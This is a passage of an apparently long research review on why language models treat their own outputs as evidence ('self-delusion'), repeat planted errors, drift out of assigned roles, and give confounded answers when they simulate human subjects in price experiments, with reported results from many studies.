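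The paper proves that such a model acts exactly like posterior sampling if it fits the training distribution perfectly and the histories are "compliant". A history is compliant if each action depends only on the history before it, not on the hidden task. Random play qualifies, as does any learning algorithm that starts without knowledge of the task. The paper also proves that all compliant sources covering the same possible histories lead to the same model. Histories with expert actions mixed in break the condition, and the model trained on them behaved differently. It did better on test histories that also contained expert actions. An arm's popularity is evidence that it is good in those histories, but treating it as evidence when the model itself chose the actions would be self-delusion.

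This method resembles counterfactual teaching, except that the learner doesn't have to act during training. Another player who is equally ignorant of the answer can supply the histories in advance. Ordinary demonstrations lack this combination of uninformed actions, their results, and the right answer.

The experiments support this on small problems. On bandits with five arms, the model explored as well as standard algorithms, although nobody had trained it to explore. In a dark room of 10 × 10 squares with a hidden goal, the model earned a reward of 61.5 when given histories of random play that averaged 1.1. Labels from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained separately on each task worked about as well as perfect labels.

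Later work has tried to relax these requirements. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does without best-action labels. Its method weights each recorded action by exp(A/η), where A is how much better the action was than the recorded policy's average, and η controls how strongly A affects the weight. With η = 1, an action one point better than average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. The resulting models matched Thompson sampling on bandits, but the method needs rewards in the records. The method also allows the recorded policy to depend on the task, so the theorem about compliant histories does not cover it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces the rewards in the histories with preferences, although its first version still uses best-action labels. *Vintix II* (2026) scales up the original approach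 to several domains of continuous control.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models have two properties that any posterior sampler must have on bandits. First, the model's choices should not change when someone reorders the history, or alters individual rewards without changing any arm's total. Second, if the model continues a history with imagined pulls and payouts, its choices should on average stay the same, because imagined data contain no information. The original type of model failed every test of the first property, and two variants that also predict rewards failed nearly all tests of both. Some of these models still performed about as well as Thompson sampling. Each test used 5,000 samples and could detect small deviations, so the failures show that the models are not exact posterior samplers, but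 not that they choose badly.

For language models, the kind of answer used in training also seems to matter. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared training on the true answers with training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian program. With unlimited data, a model trained on the true answers should learn the right probabilities, since it can only predict their average. In practice, only training on the program's outputs led to nearly Bayesian behaviour. A teacher that shows the right degree of uncertainty may therefore be more useful than one that always gives the true answer.

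### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers already train language models on their own outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes replies and training favours the ones people prefer. Douglas and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that this training makes models more capable partly because it removes self-delusion. They proved that a model's forecasts become correct if it learns perfectly from the results of its own actions, and they showed a large improvement in a small transformer on a toy padlock problem. They name full-scale language models as the next step.

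The proof requires that the world's response depend on the hidden fact and that the training data include that response. A coding agent that runs its program and sees the tests fail meets this condition, but a chat model may not meet it. Training on rewards discourages self-delusion only where the delusion lowers the reward, and if the people who rate the fast-food assistant don't know the menu either, they may prefer an assistant that confidently sticks to cheeseburgers.

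Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, come closer to the condition without using rewards. They place a language model in each situation from an expert's recording, have it try several actions, and save what happens next, such as the error message after an invalid date on a booking site. In one variant, the model learns to predict these results and then trains on the expert's actions. In the other, it learns from written comparisons between its own actions and the expert's. Both variants beat plain imitation across eight environments, including websites and tool use, and matched or beat it with half the expert data or less. They were also better starting points for later reinforcement learning.

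Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to wider experience and better knowledge of consequences, and they did not test for self-delusion. Their data would only partly correct it, because each trial starts from a situation that an informed expert reached. If an imitator takes over on the bridge just after an expert has slowed down, the bridge is icy on 69% of mornings. If the imitator itself slowed down at random, the bridge is icy on 20%. To learn the 20% figure, the imitator must also make the earlier choices itself, or learn from someone who made them without hearing the radio.

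## Do current language models treat their own output as evidence?

The fast-food assistant that goes back to cheeseburgers is an invented example. Real language models do often repeat their mistakes and build on them, but self-delusion is only one possible reason. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong date for a battle and then gets the next question wrong too. There are three explanations, and they predict different things:

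- Self-delusion about hidden context: the assistant guessed the date and then took its guess as a sign that the date was right. It should go wrong on questions that depend on the date, but not on others.
- Inference about the writer: the wrong date made the text look like the work of a careless person. Errors should become more common on unrelated questions too, even when the answer is in plain view.
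- Pattern copying: anything already in the text becomes more likely to appear again, whatever it says. The same date should come back even after someone has marked it as wrong.

### Running sums with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task with no hidden information. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so one wrong total doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

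In tests of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of a run without mistakes would not fall below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also dropped as the conversations went on.

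To find out why models become less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

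Self-delusion about hidden context cannot explain this, because the dictionary is in the prompt and an earlier mistake is no evidence about the number that belongs to the next word. The mistake may be evidence about the writer, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. They also compare the effect to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples. Here, the earlier wrong totals would serve as examples of bad addition. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The models also hadn't written the planted answers, so the result concerns text in the assistant's turns, whether or not the model wrote it.

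Qwen3 models that reason before they answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues consider two possible causes: reinforcement learning had trained the models to aim for correct answers, and the history they read did not include their earlier reasoning. They also note that the models' reasoning never referred to earlier answers. Ordinary models told to think step by step still got worse as the planted errors increased, so reasoning text alone was not enough to prevent the decline.

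Hiding the older turns helped too, though this works only because the task never needs more than the latest total. Self-checking helped less. Gemma3 models told to verify their previous total did better at first, but the checks filled the context window and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

Sinha and colleagues also read published notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Nobody edited the histories of those runs, so these figures measure only how often agents kept repeating a mistake.

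### Counting, recognising and adding

A single accuracy score mixes different kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking mode off. For each record, the model wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

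Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%. The late recognition errors involved codes last seen at least 150 steps earlier and new codes that the model labelled as old. The error rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, though this result is based on a few errors. Some of the decline in long runs therefore seems unrelated to a model reading its own mistakes.

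Serval then altered one of the model's own lines so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a line stating the last valid count came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. The model was relying on its own output, which was sensible because its previous line normally holds the right count and the task requires carrying that number forward.

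Another of Serval's results is evidence against the careless-writer explanation. When a block of irrelevant text came before every message, the counter was wrong in 63% of lines on one machine. Yet the model made mistakes in copying and adding on 0.58% of steps, compared with 0.77% without the block. If its wrong counts had marked the writer as careless, these other errors should have increased too. The test is weak, because a count that slips once and then rises steadily by one still looks careful.

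### Wrong drafts and failed calls

Thinking does not protect every model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and then had them solve the problem themselves. The wrong drafts came from strong open models. These are the results on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
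|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Cheng and colleagues measured how similar models' attempts were in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. When models were shown a wrong draft, their new attempts were structurally closer to it than attempts made without a draft. Accuracy on most tasks still fell substantially when the prompt said the draft was wrong. If the models had been treating the draft as evidence about the answer, that label should have cancelled its effect. Copying explains the result better, and models copy other models' text as well as their own.

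The clearest case of copying comes from small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that all six models it tested became more likely to write a software tool call after a transcript showed that same call failing. When a program always picked the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so that part came from the presence of the call itself. In the five-armed bandit, a failed pull could make an arm look better because even the best arm sometimes fails. That reasoning doesn't apply to a failed call when the error message explains what is wrong with it.

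Larger models also repeat wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by up to 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. In tests on smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. The repetitions add no information about the problem, so the models seem to be copying the mistake, or inferring that the writer never changes their mind. Even a correct sample solution made the models' later solutions less varied. Adding planted mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning improved performance in such conversations by 43–60% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

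### Mistakes that models defend

A model that has stated something false may go on to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing in 2023. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested the effect by varying how much of a model's answer so far was correct. More errors early in the answer led to more errors later, and its length had a separate effect.

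Snowballing looks like self-delusion, but it could also happen if the model can still tell what is true and merely fails to write it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared these possibilities by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

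A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

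The word "Wait" contains no facts, so it should not have brought back the right answer if the error had changed what the model took to be true. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, where typical example replies contain no words that signal a correction. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. On this account, the model has learned a fact about the writer, namely that assistants don't contradict themselves.

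Tsui could not separate the effect of authorship from that of turn position, because the model is in the middle of a turn after an error in its own reply but starts a new turn after an error in the user's message. His results are also limited to questions whose answers the models could work out. When he moved errors that models had made on their own into the user's message, the models caught only 4–11% of them. Some of the errors they missed may involve facts the models never knew, where self-delusion would be possible.

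Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, started with a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from memory. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made explicit corrections significantly more common. On arithmetic, for instance, Llama-3.3-70B never corrected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory note. The final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A model's failure to correct its own claim is therefore poor evidence that it accepts the claim.

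### Answers whose writers knew more

In most of these tests, the model could check the facts. Fine-tuning can create the hidden context that self-delusion requires. When people write example answers using knowledge the model lacks, it can learn to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them.

Two studies tested this. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's false answers on unfamiliar subjects resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Developers can therefore change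 the behaviour by relabelling those examples, for instance with "I don't know".

A predictor that averages over hidden causes should behave this way. If the writers always name a person's birthplace, the best prediction for an unfamiliar person spreads probability over many towns. Sampling from that prediction produces one town, usually the wrong one. "I don't know" has almost no probability, because no writer needed to say it.

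Language models can begin to hallucinate without a separate fine-tuning stage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed models as they learned facts about individuals and found that they began to hallucinate about new individuals at the same time as they learned about those in the training data. Later fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged the models' earlier knowledge, and mixing in the old facts prevented only part of the loss.

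These results are the best evidence that missing context affects language models. The model makes a statement as an informed writer would, just as the imitator in the two-box game opens a box as if it knew where the prize was. But the results cover only the first step of self-delusion, and don't show whether a model that has named a town at random then treats its own answer as evidence that the town is right.

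### Buttons that models keep pressing

Bandit tasks come closer to a full test, because the best arm is hidden and the model must choose repeatedly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) described such tasks in words to Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten arms and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65% when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models settled early on the best arm they had tried so far.

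In a second test, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, and its choices became less certain as the repetitions increased.

Schmied and colleagues compare the small model's behaviour to the copycat problem in robots. The behaviour would also fit self-delusion. In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, a model that conditions on its own pulls as evidence doubles the odds that an arm is the best one each time it pulls that arm and fails, so ten failures in a row multiply the odds by about 1,000. A model that treated the history as an expert's would be right to follow it. Neither explanation fits the largest model, which learned from its rewards but explored too little.

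Reinforcement learning on the models' own play, with written reasoning before each choice, made them explore more, though still too little. It also made their choices match their reasoning more often. Before this training, 87% of their written reasoning was correct, but even when it was correct, they chose the greedy action 64% of the time. If practice reduces self-delusion, we would expect more exploration, but rewards would also increase exploration by discouraging unprofitable copying.

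In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, which had to cross a small, fully visible maze. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its next move followed that reasoning. The maze has no hidden facts, so the result shows how strongly reasoning text steers a model's actions, but not whether the model draws conclusions about the world from that text.

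### Customers who turn into sellers

Models can also switch out of their assigned role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent and a seller agent negotiate over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations and counted how often an agent took over its partner's role. In one case, a customer agent began to offer packages as if it worked for the hotel.

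Failure rates varied widely with the model and the setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 64–73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2–10%, while GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying cars. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The failures began at turn 7.6 on average. Most did not show up in the usual measure of success, because 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal.

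These failures suggest that the models infer the agent's identity from the conversation. As a conversation fills up with a seller's phrases, more such phrases become likely. Models playing customers failed more often than those playing sellers, perhaps because, as Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest, training gives models more practice in representing a business. However, the failures would look much the same if the models were simply copying their partner's language.

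Their most effective remedy relies on the model conditioning on its own words. When each reply had to begin with a short description of the agent's role, the rate fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude models they tested. An interventional policy would lose this benefit, just as it would fail to imitate the agents who always go left or always go right.

### Agents that trust their records

Results from tests on models from 2026 are more mixed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, gave gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 unfinished tasks in which another agent had entered a wrong value, such as a wrong meal in a weekly plan. They restored 319 such situations exactly and changed only the record of what had happened. When they added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, the models filled in 66% of the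 next few entries correctly, compared with 51% after a note without content. When they changed the record to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the rate fell from 50% to 44%.

Simple copying would have produced the opposite result, because the altered record showed the correct value. The models seem to have treated the record as a report on the state of the plan. That does not explain the whole loss, because more of it occurred in other entries than in the one the record misreported.

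In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues altered the message a database returned after an agent's action. When the action had no effect, a false report of success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the action worked, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. These agents learned from the reported results of their actions, as both the conditional and the interventional policy would. The experiments don't show whether the agents also treated their own choice of action as evidence.

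Earlier errors do not necessarily lead to more errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have treated their successful corrections as evidence of a careful writer, but they may also have reused fixes that worked before, and some types of error are easier to fix.

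### Which words are the model's own?

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them from text from other sources. Pre-training does not reward this ability. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that models learn it in later training. They measured entropy, which is low when a model's predictions for the next token are concentrated on a few options. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B's chat version showed this gap, but its base version did not.

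The gap was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. In OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, it first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turns. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to text in other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it further.

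Llama could also report when someone else had written the beginning of its reply, apparently by comparing the reply with what it had been about to say. When G. and Lindsey edited the stored information about the user's question so that it matched the planted text, the reports almost disappeared. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models check their earlier intentions to tell intended from unintended output. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers a narrower reading, in which models recognise the style of the assistant character that training gave them.

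A model can recognise its own words and still treat them as evidence, whereas an interventional policy would discount them. The chat models became more certain of their next words after reading their own text, but entropy does not distinguish certainty about wording from certainty about facts. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, because even base models make sharper predictions after predictable text, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. G. and Lindsey also used older models and simple prompts, and did not test agents carrying out tasks.

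Chat formats, unlike a single stream of text, label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. What a model learns from the label depends on its training. If informed people wrote the example replies used in fine-tuning, the assistant label is a sign that the words can be trusted. It is no longer such a sign in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the assistant's turns itself.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

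None of these studies combines a hidden fact, a free guess by the model and a measure of belief that copying cannot affect. A text version of the fast-food example could combine all three. The restaurant serves either cheeseburgers or tacos, with equal probability. The prompt includes sample conversations by staff who had seen the menu, but the model has not. The model names a dish and must then choose which dish to send a customer, earning 10 points if the restaurant serves it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, it can give up 2 points to see the menu.

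Looking at the menu yields 8 points and guessing yields 5 on average, so looking is the right choice. Suppose the staff in the examples named the right dish 95% of the time. A self-deluded model would assign its own guess a probability of 95%, calculate an expected score of 9.5 points without looking, and skip the menu. If the staff were right only 60% of the time, it would calculate an expected score of 6 points and look. A model that only repeats the name of the dish, or stays in character as someone who named it, should not change its decision about the menu. The same conversation could also include simple sums, with a wrong answer planted in one of the assistant's earlier turns.

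| Change to the prompt | Self-delusion | Inference about the writer | Pattern copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff in the examples are right 95% of the time instead of 60% | The model stops looking at the menu | No change | No change |
| An earlier sum in the assistant's turn is wrong | No change | More mistakes in new sums | The same wrong number returns |
| The prompt says that a random program inserted the dish and the wrong sum | The model looks at the menu again | The extra mistakes disappear | The same words still return |

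Researchers could run this test on each of OLMo-3's training checkpoints, once with a dish the model chose and once with a dish inserted into its turn without telling the model. If later training teaches a model to treat its own words as interventions, self-delusion should fade for the dishes it chose. It could persist for inserted dishes if the model wrongly attributes them to someone who had seen the menu.

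## Can simulated people answer causal questions?

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of human subjects. They describe a person in a prompt, such as a 30-year-old man in a grocery shop, and have the model answer as that person. They may want to know how a population would answer a survey, what one particular customer would say, or how sales would change if a shop raised its prices. Only the last question is causal. It raises the same problem as the icy bridge, where an imitator treats its own choice as evidence about facts it cannot see. In a simulated experiment the researcher makes the choice, but the model may still treat it as evidence about such facts.

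### A higher price suggests a different shop

In this made-up example, a city has equal numbers of shoppers in discount and expensive shops, and a model has learned from sales records how often they buy a case of cola.

| | Cola costs $6 | Cola costs $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who buy, in discount shops | 20% | 10% |
| Shoppers who buy, in expensive shops | 90% | 60% |
| Share of shoppers seeing this price who are in a discount shop | 80% | 20% |
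| Shoppers who buy, in the records | 34% | 50% |
| Shoppers who buy if someone sets this price in every shop | 55% | 35% |

A higher price reduces sales in both kinds of shop, but sales rise with price in the combined records because shoppers who see the cola at $8 are mostly in expensive shops. If a prompt gives the price but not the shop, a good predictor of the records will give 50% for $8, although the causal answer is 35%.

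Randomly assigning prices to simulated shoppers does not remove confounding. Human participants have incomes and shopping habits before the experimenter assigns them a price, so random assignment gives the groups similar incomes and habits on average. A model fills in a simulated shopper's income and habits after it is given the price, so they can depend on the price.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, write out the difference. Let L be the description in the prompt, X everything else about the person, a the treatment and Y the response:

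- human experiment: E[Y | do(a), L] = Σ_x E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | L)
- simulated experiment: E[Y | a, L] = Σ_x E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

Only the weights differ, as they did in the back-door formula for the bridge. Lin and colleagues call the change in the simulated person "user drift". In their example, two copies of the same 30-year-old man talk to different health coaches. The model may simulate him as a serious athlete with the coach who uses technical language, and as someone less active with the coach who speaks in general terms. If the less active man is happier with his coach, that may be because the coach is better or because the man is easier to please.

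### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025) measured this effect with groceries in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, first circulated in 2023. They tested 40 popular products at 11 evenly spaced prices, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, they drew 50 answers from GPT-4o mini, or 22,000 answers per type of prompt.

They first had the model fill in blanks about the shopping trip. As the stated price rose, so did the price the customer had supposedly paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. These correlations are plausible in real shops, but in an experiment, a price drawn at random cannot change what the customer paid last time.

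Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy the product. They put a similar question to 1,000 people from a representative US panel and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Human demand fell as the price rose. Simulated demand rose at first and then fell, and it still did so when they left out the price of zero, which shoppers rarely see.

### Describing the shopper and the shop

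One remedy is to state the missing details in the prompt, much as an analyst adjusts for confounders. Gui and Toubia generated 500 simulated shoppers per product, with ages, incomes, occupations and other traits, and showed the same shoppers every price. This only partly corrected the demand curve, because the prompt still left out details such as the price of competing brands.

Adding a competing price to the Coca-Cola prompt created a new fault. With a rival brand priced at $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola, every simulated shopper bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers differ in taste and often don't check the other price, but mentioning that price in the prompt made it the deciding factor for the simulated shoppers.

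A variable in a prompt can change the simulated person's decision because it enters before the decision is made, whereas adjusting for a variable after a human experiment cannot change how the participants behaved. Gui and Toubia tested this trade-off with data from a panel whose members had answered the same price questions and many others. They added groups of traits to the prompt one at a time and measured the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase.

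| Traits in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic traits | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 traits, including impatience and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 traits, including financial literacy and concern for the environment | 0.203 |
| 30 traits, including five measures of personality | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait to the prompt more than halved the error, but adding more traits reversed most of that improvement. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. They added the traits in only one order, so it is unclear from the table whether the error rose again because of the number of traits or because of which traits they added.

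### Telling the model that the price is random

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different right answers into the same prompt. A prompt that says the cola costs $8 could be used to ask what shoppers do when they happen to find that price, P(buy | price), or what they do when someone sets it, P(buy | do(price)). In the example of the two kinds of shop, the answers are 50% and 35%. Because the prompt is the same, a model that answers one question correctly must get the other wrong, however capable it is.

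This proof does not establish which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect models to answer the first question, because models learn mostly from observational data. Adding detail to a prompt can make it more ambiguous. If a prompt mentions a price, a soda tax and an article about sugar, the model cannot determine which one the researcher varied.

Their solution is to describe the experiment to the model, which they call unblinding. Researchers normally hide the design from human subjects so that they don't adjust their behaviour to it. In the unblinded prompt, the model plays an expert who predicts a customer's answer. The prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. A randomly drawn price carries no information about the shop, so for a perfect predictor

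P(buy | price, price drawn at random) = P(buy | do(price))

Unblinding reduced the average error of every model tested by between 1% and more than 60%, and the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included reasoning models. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell by a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397. These errors are large, because someone who answered 50% every time could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

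The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning randomness, because the unblinded prompt also changes the model's role from customer to expert. It also reveals the regular price, which is exactly the middle of the stated range, leaving the model less reason to infer that price from the current one. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that a model given the design may put too much weight on artefacts of the set-up.

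Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on their human survey. They divided the products into four groups, such as drinks and household supplies, trained on three groups and tested on the fourth. In a second version, they mixed in 10,000 Amazon records, which include purchases but no decisions against buying. The table gives the average errors.

| Training | Tested with a blinded prompt | Tested with an unblinded prompt |
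|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement came from training on human answers to randomly chosen prices. Describing the study design helped a little when the survey was the only source, and much more when misleading records were mixed in. In the mixed case, the description may have worked as a label that distinguished survey data from Amazon data. The model could use such a label without understanding what randomisation implies.

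### What human subjects fill in for themselves

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, answer Gui and Toubia by pointing out that human subjects also guess at details an experimenter leaves out. They consider the problem one of external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other settings.

Horton and colleagues give the example of a simulated employer hiring a dishwasher. One applicant has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, and the other has none and asks for $13. In some scenarios, a minimum wage raises any request below $15 to $15. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt did not mention a typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave $12 as typical. When the prompt gave no typical wage, the models may have guessed it from the applicants' requests,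 as Horton and colleagues expect a human manager would. Both experiments assign the minimum wage at random, so both measure a causal effect, though perhaps not one that holds elsewhere.

The parallel holds for beliefs about the setting. A human shopper who sees cola at twice the usual price may conclude that the shop is expensive. This conclusion is part of the price's effect on the shopper, so a simulation ought to reproduce it. But in a simulation, the price can also change the shopper's income or last month's receipt, which it cannot do for a human shopper. The wage example does not test this case, because an employer could reasonably infer the typical wage during the experiment.

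Gui and Toubia's survey is a partial test. Their human subjects received questions as sparse as the model's and were free to fill in the gaps, yet their demand did not initially rise with price. The comparison is weaker because the model saw one product and one price at a time, while each person answered questions about all 40 products, at prices from zero to double the usual level, and may have realised that the prices were arbitrary.

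Lin and colleagues describe drift as a failure of internal validity, meaning that the comparison is unsound even within the experiment. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the subject is the language model or the person it simulates. A random change to the prompt does reveal how that change affects the model's answers, but if the subject is a simulated 30-year-old man, the experiment may be comparing two different men.

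### Questions whose answers should not change

Researchers can measure drift by asking simulated people about things the treatment cannot affect, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call such questions negative controls. Lin and colleagues compare the answers under two treatments using total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the percentages of "yes" answers.

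Lin and colleagues gave each simulated person an age and a sex. In one test, the person read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In two others, the person talked to an agent that praised or criticized a book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. In models from several developers, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between treatments. The two smallest and oldest models showed very little of this drift in the film test. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because drift comes from a model's skill at inferring unstated facts from context. More capable models may therefore drift more.

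To reduce drift, the researchers asked the simulated people further questions under both treatments, picked one of the resulting sets of answers at random and added it to the description. They then started again, with both treatments using the same, more detailed description. In the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, while adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The estimated treatment effects shifted in the early rounds before settling. For GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure made little difference in the conversations.

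Some of the measured distance is noise, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 30 answers per treatment and even odds of "yes", two identical groups would differ by about 10 percentage points on average. If a fuller description made one answer 90% likely, that average would fall to about 6 points. Part of the later decline could therefore reflect more uniform answers, but this would not explain why generic traits increased the distance.

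### The record of simulated experiments

Simulated experiments have predicted many real results despite these problems. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects correlated with 476 real ones at r = 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The later journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not appeared by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory alone cannot explain them.

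GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, but correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use the forecast to choose the best message but not to decide whether the message is worth its cost. Drift could cause such exaggeration if a statement in favour of a policy leads the model to simulate someone who already liked the policy, but the correlations cannot show whether drift was the cause.

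Other comparisons are less favourable:

- In 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations in the journal version were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.
- *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the GPT-4 forecasts correlated poorly with field experiments, and with differences in effects between demographic groups.
- Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.
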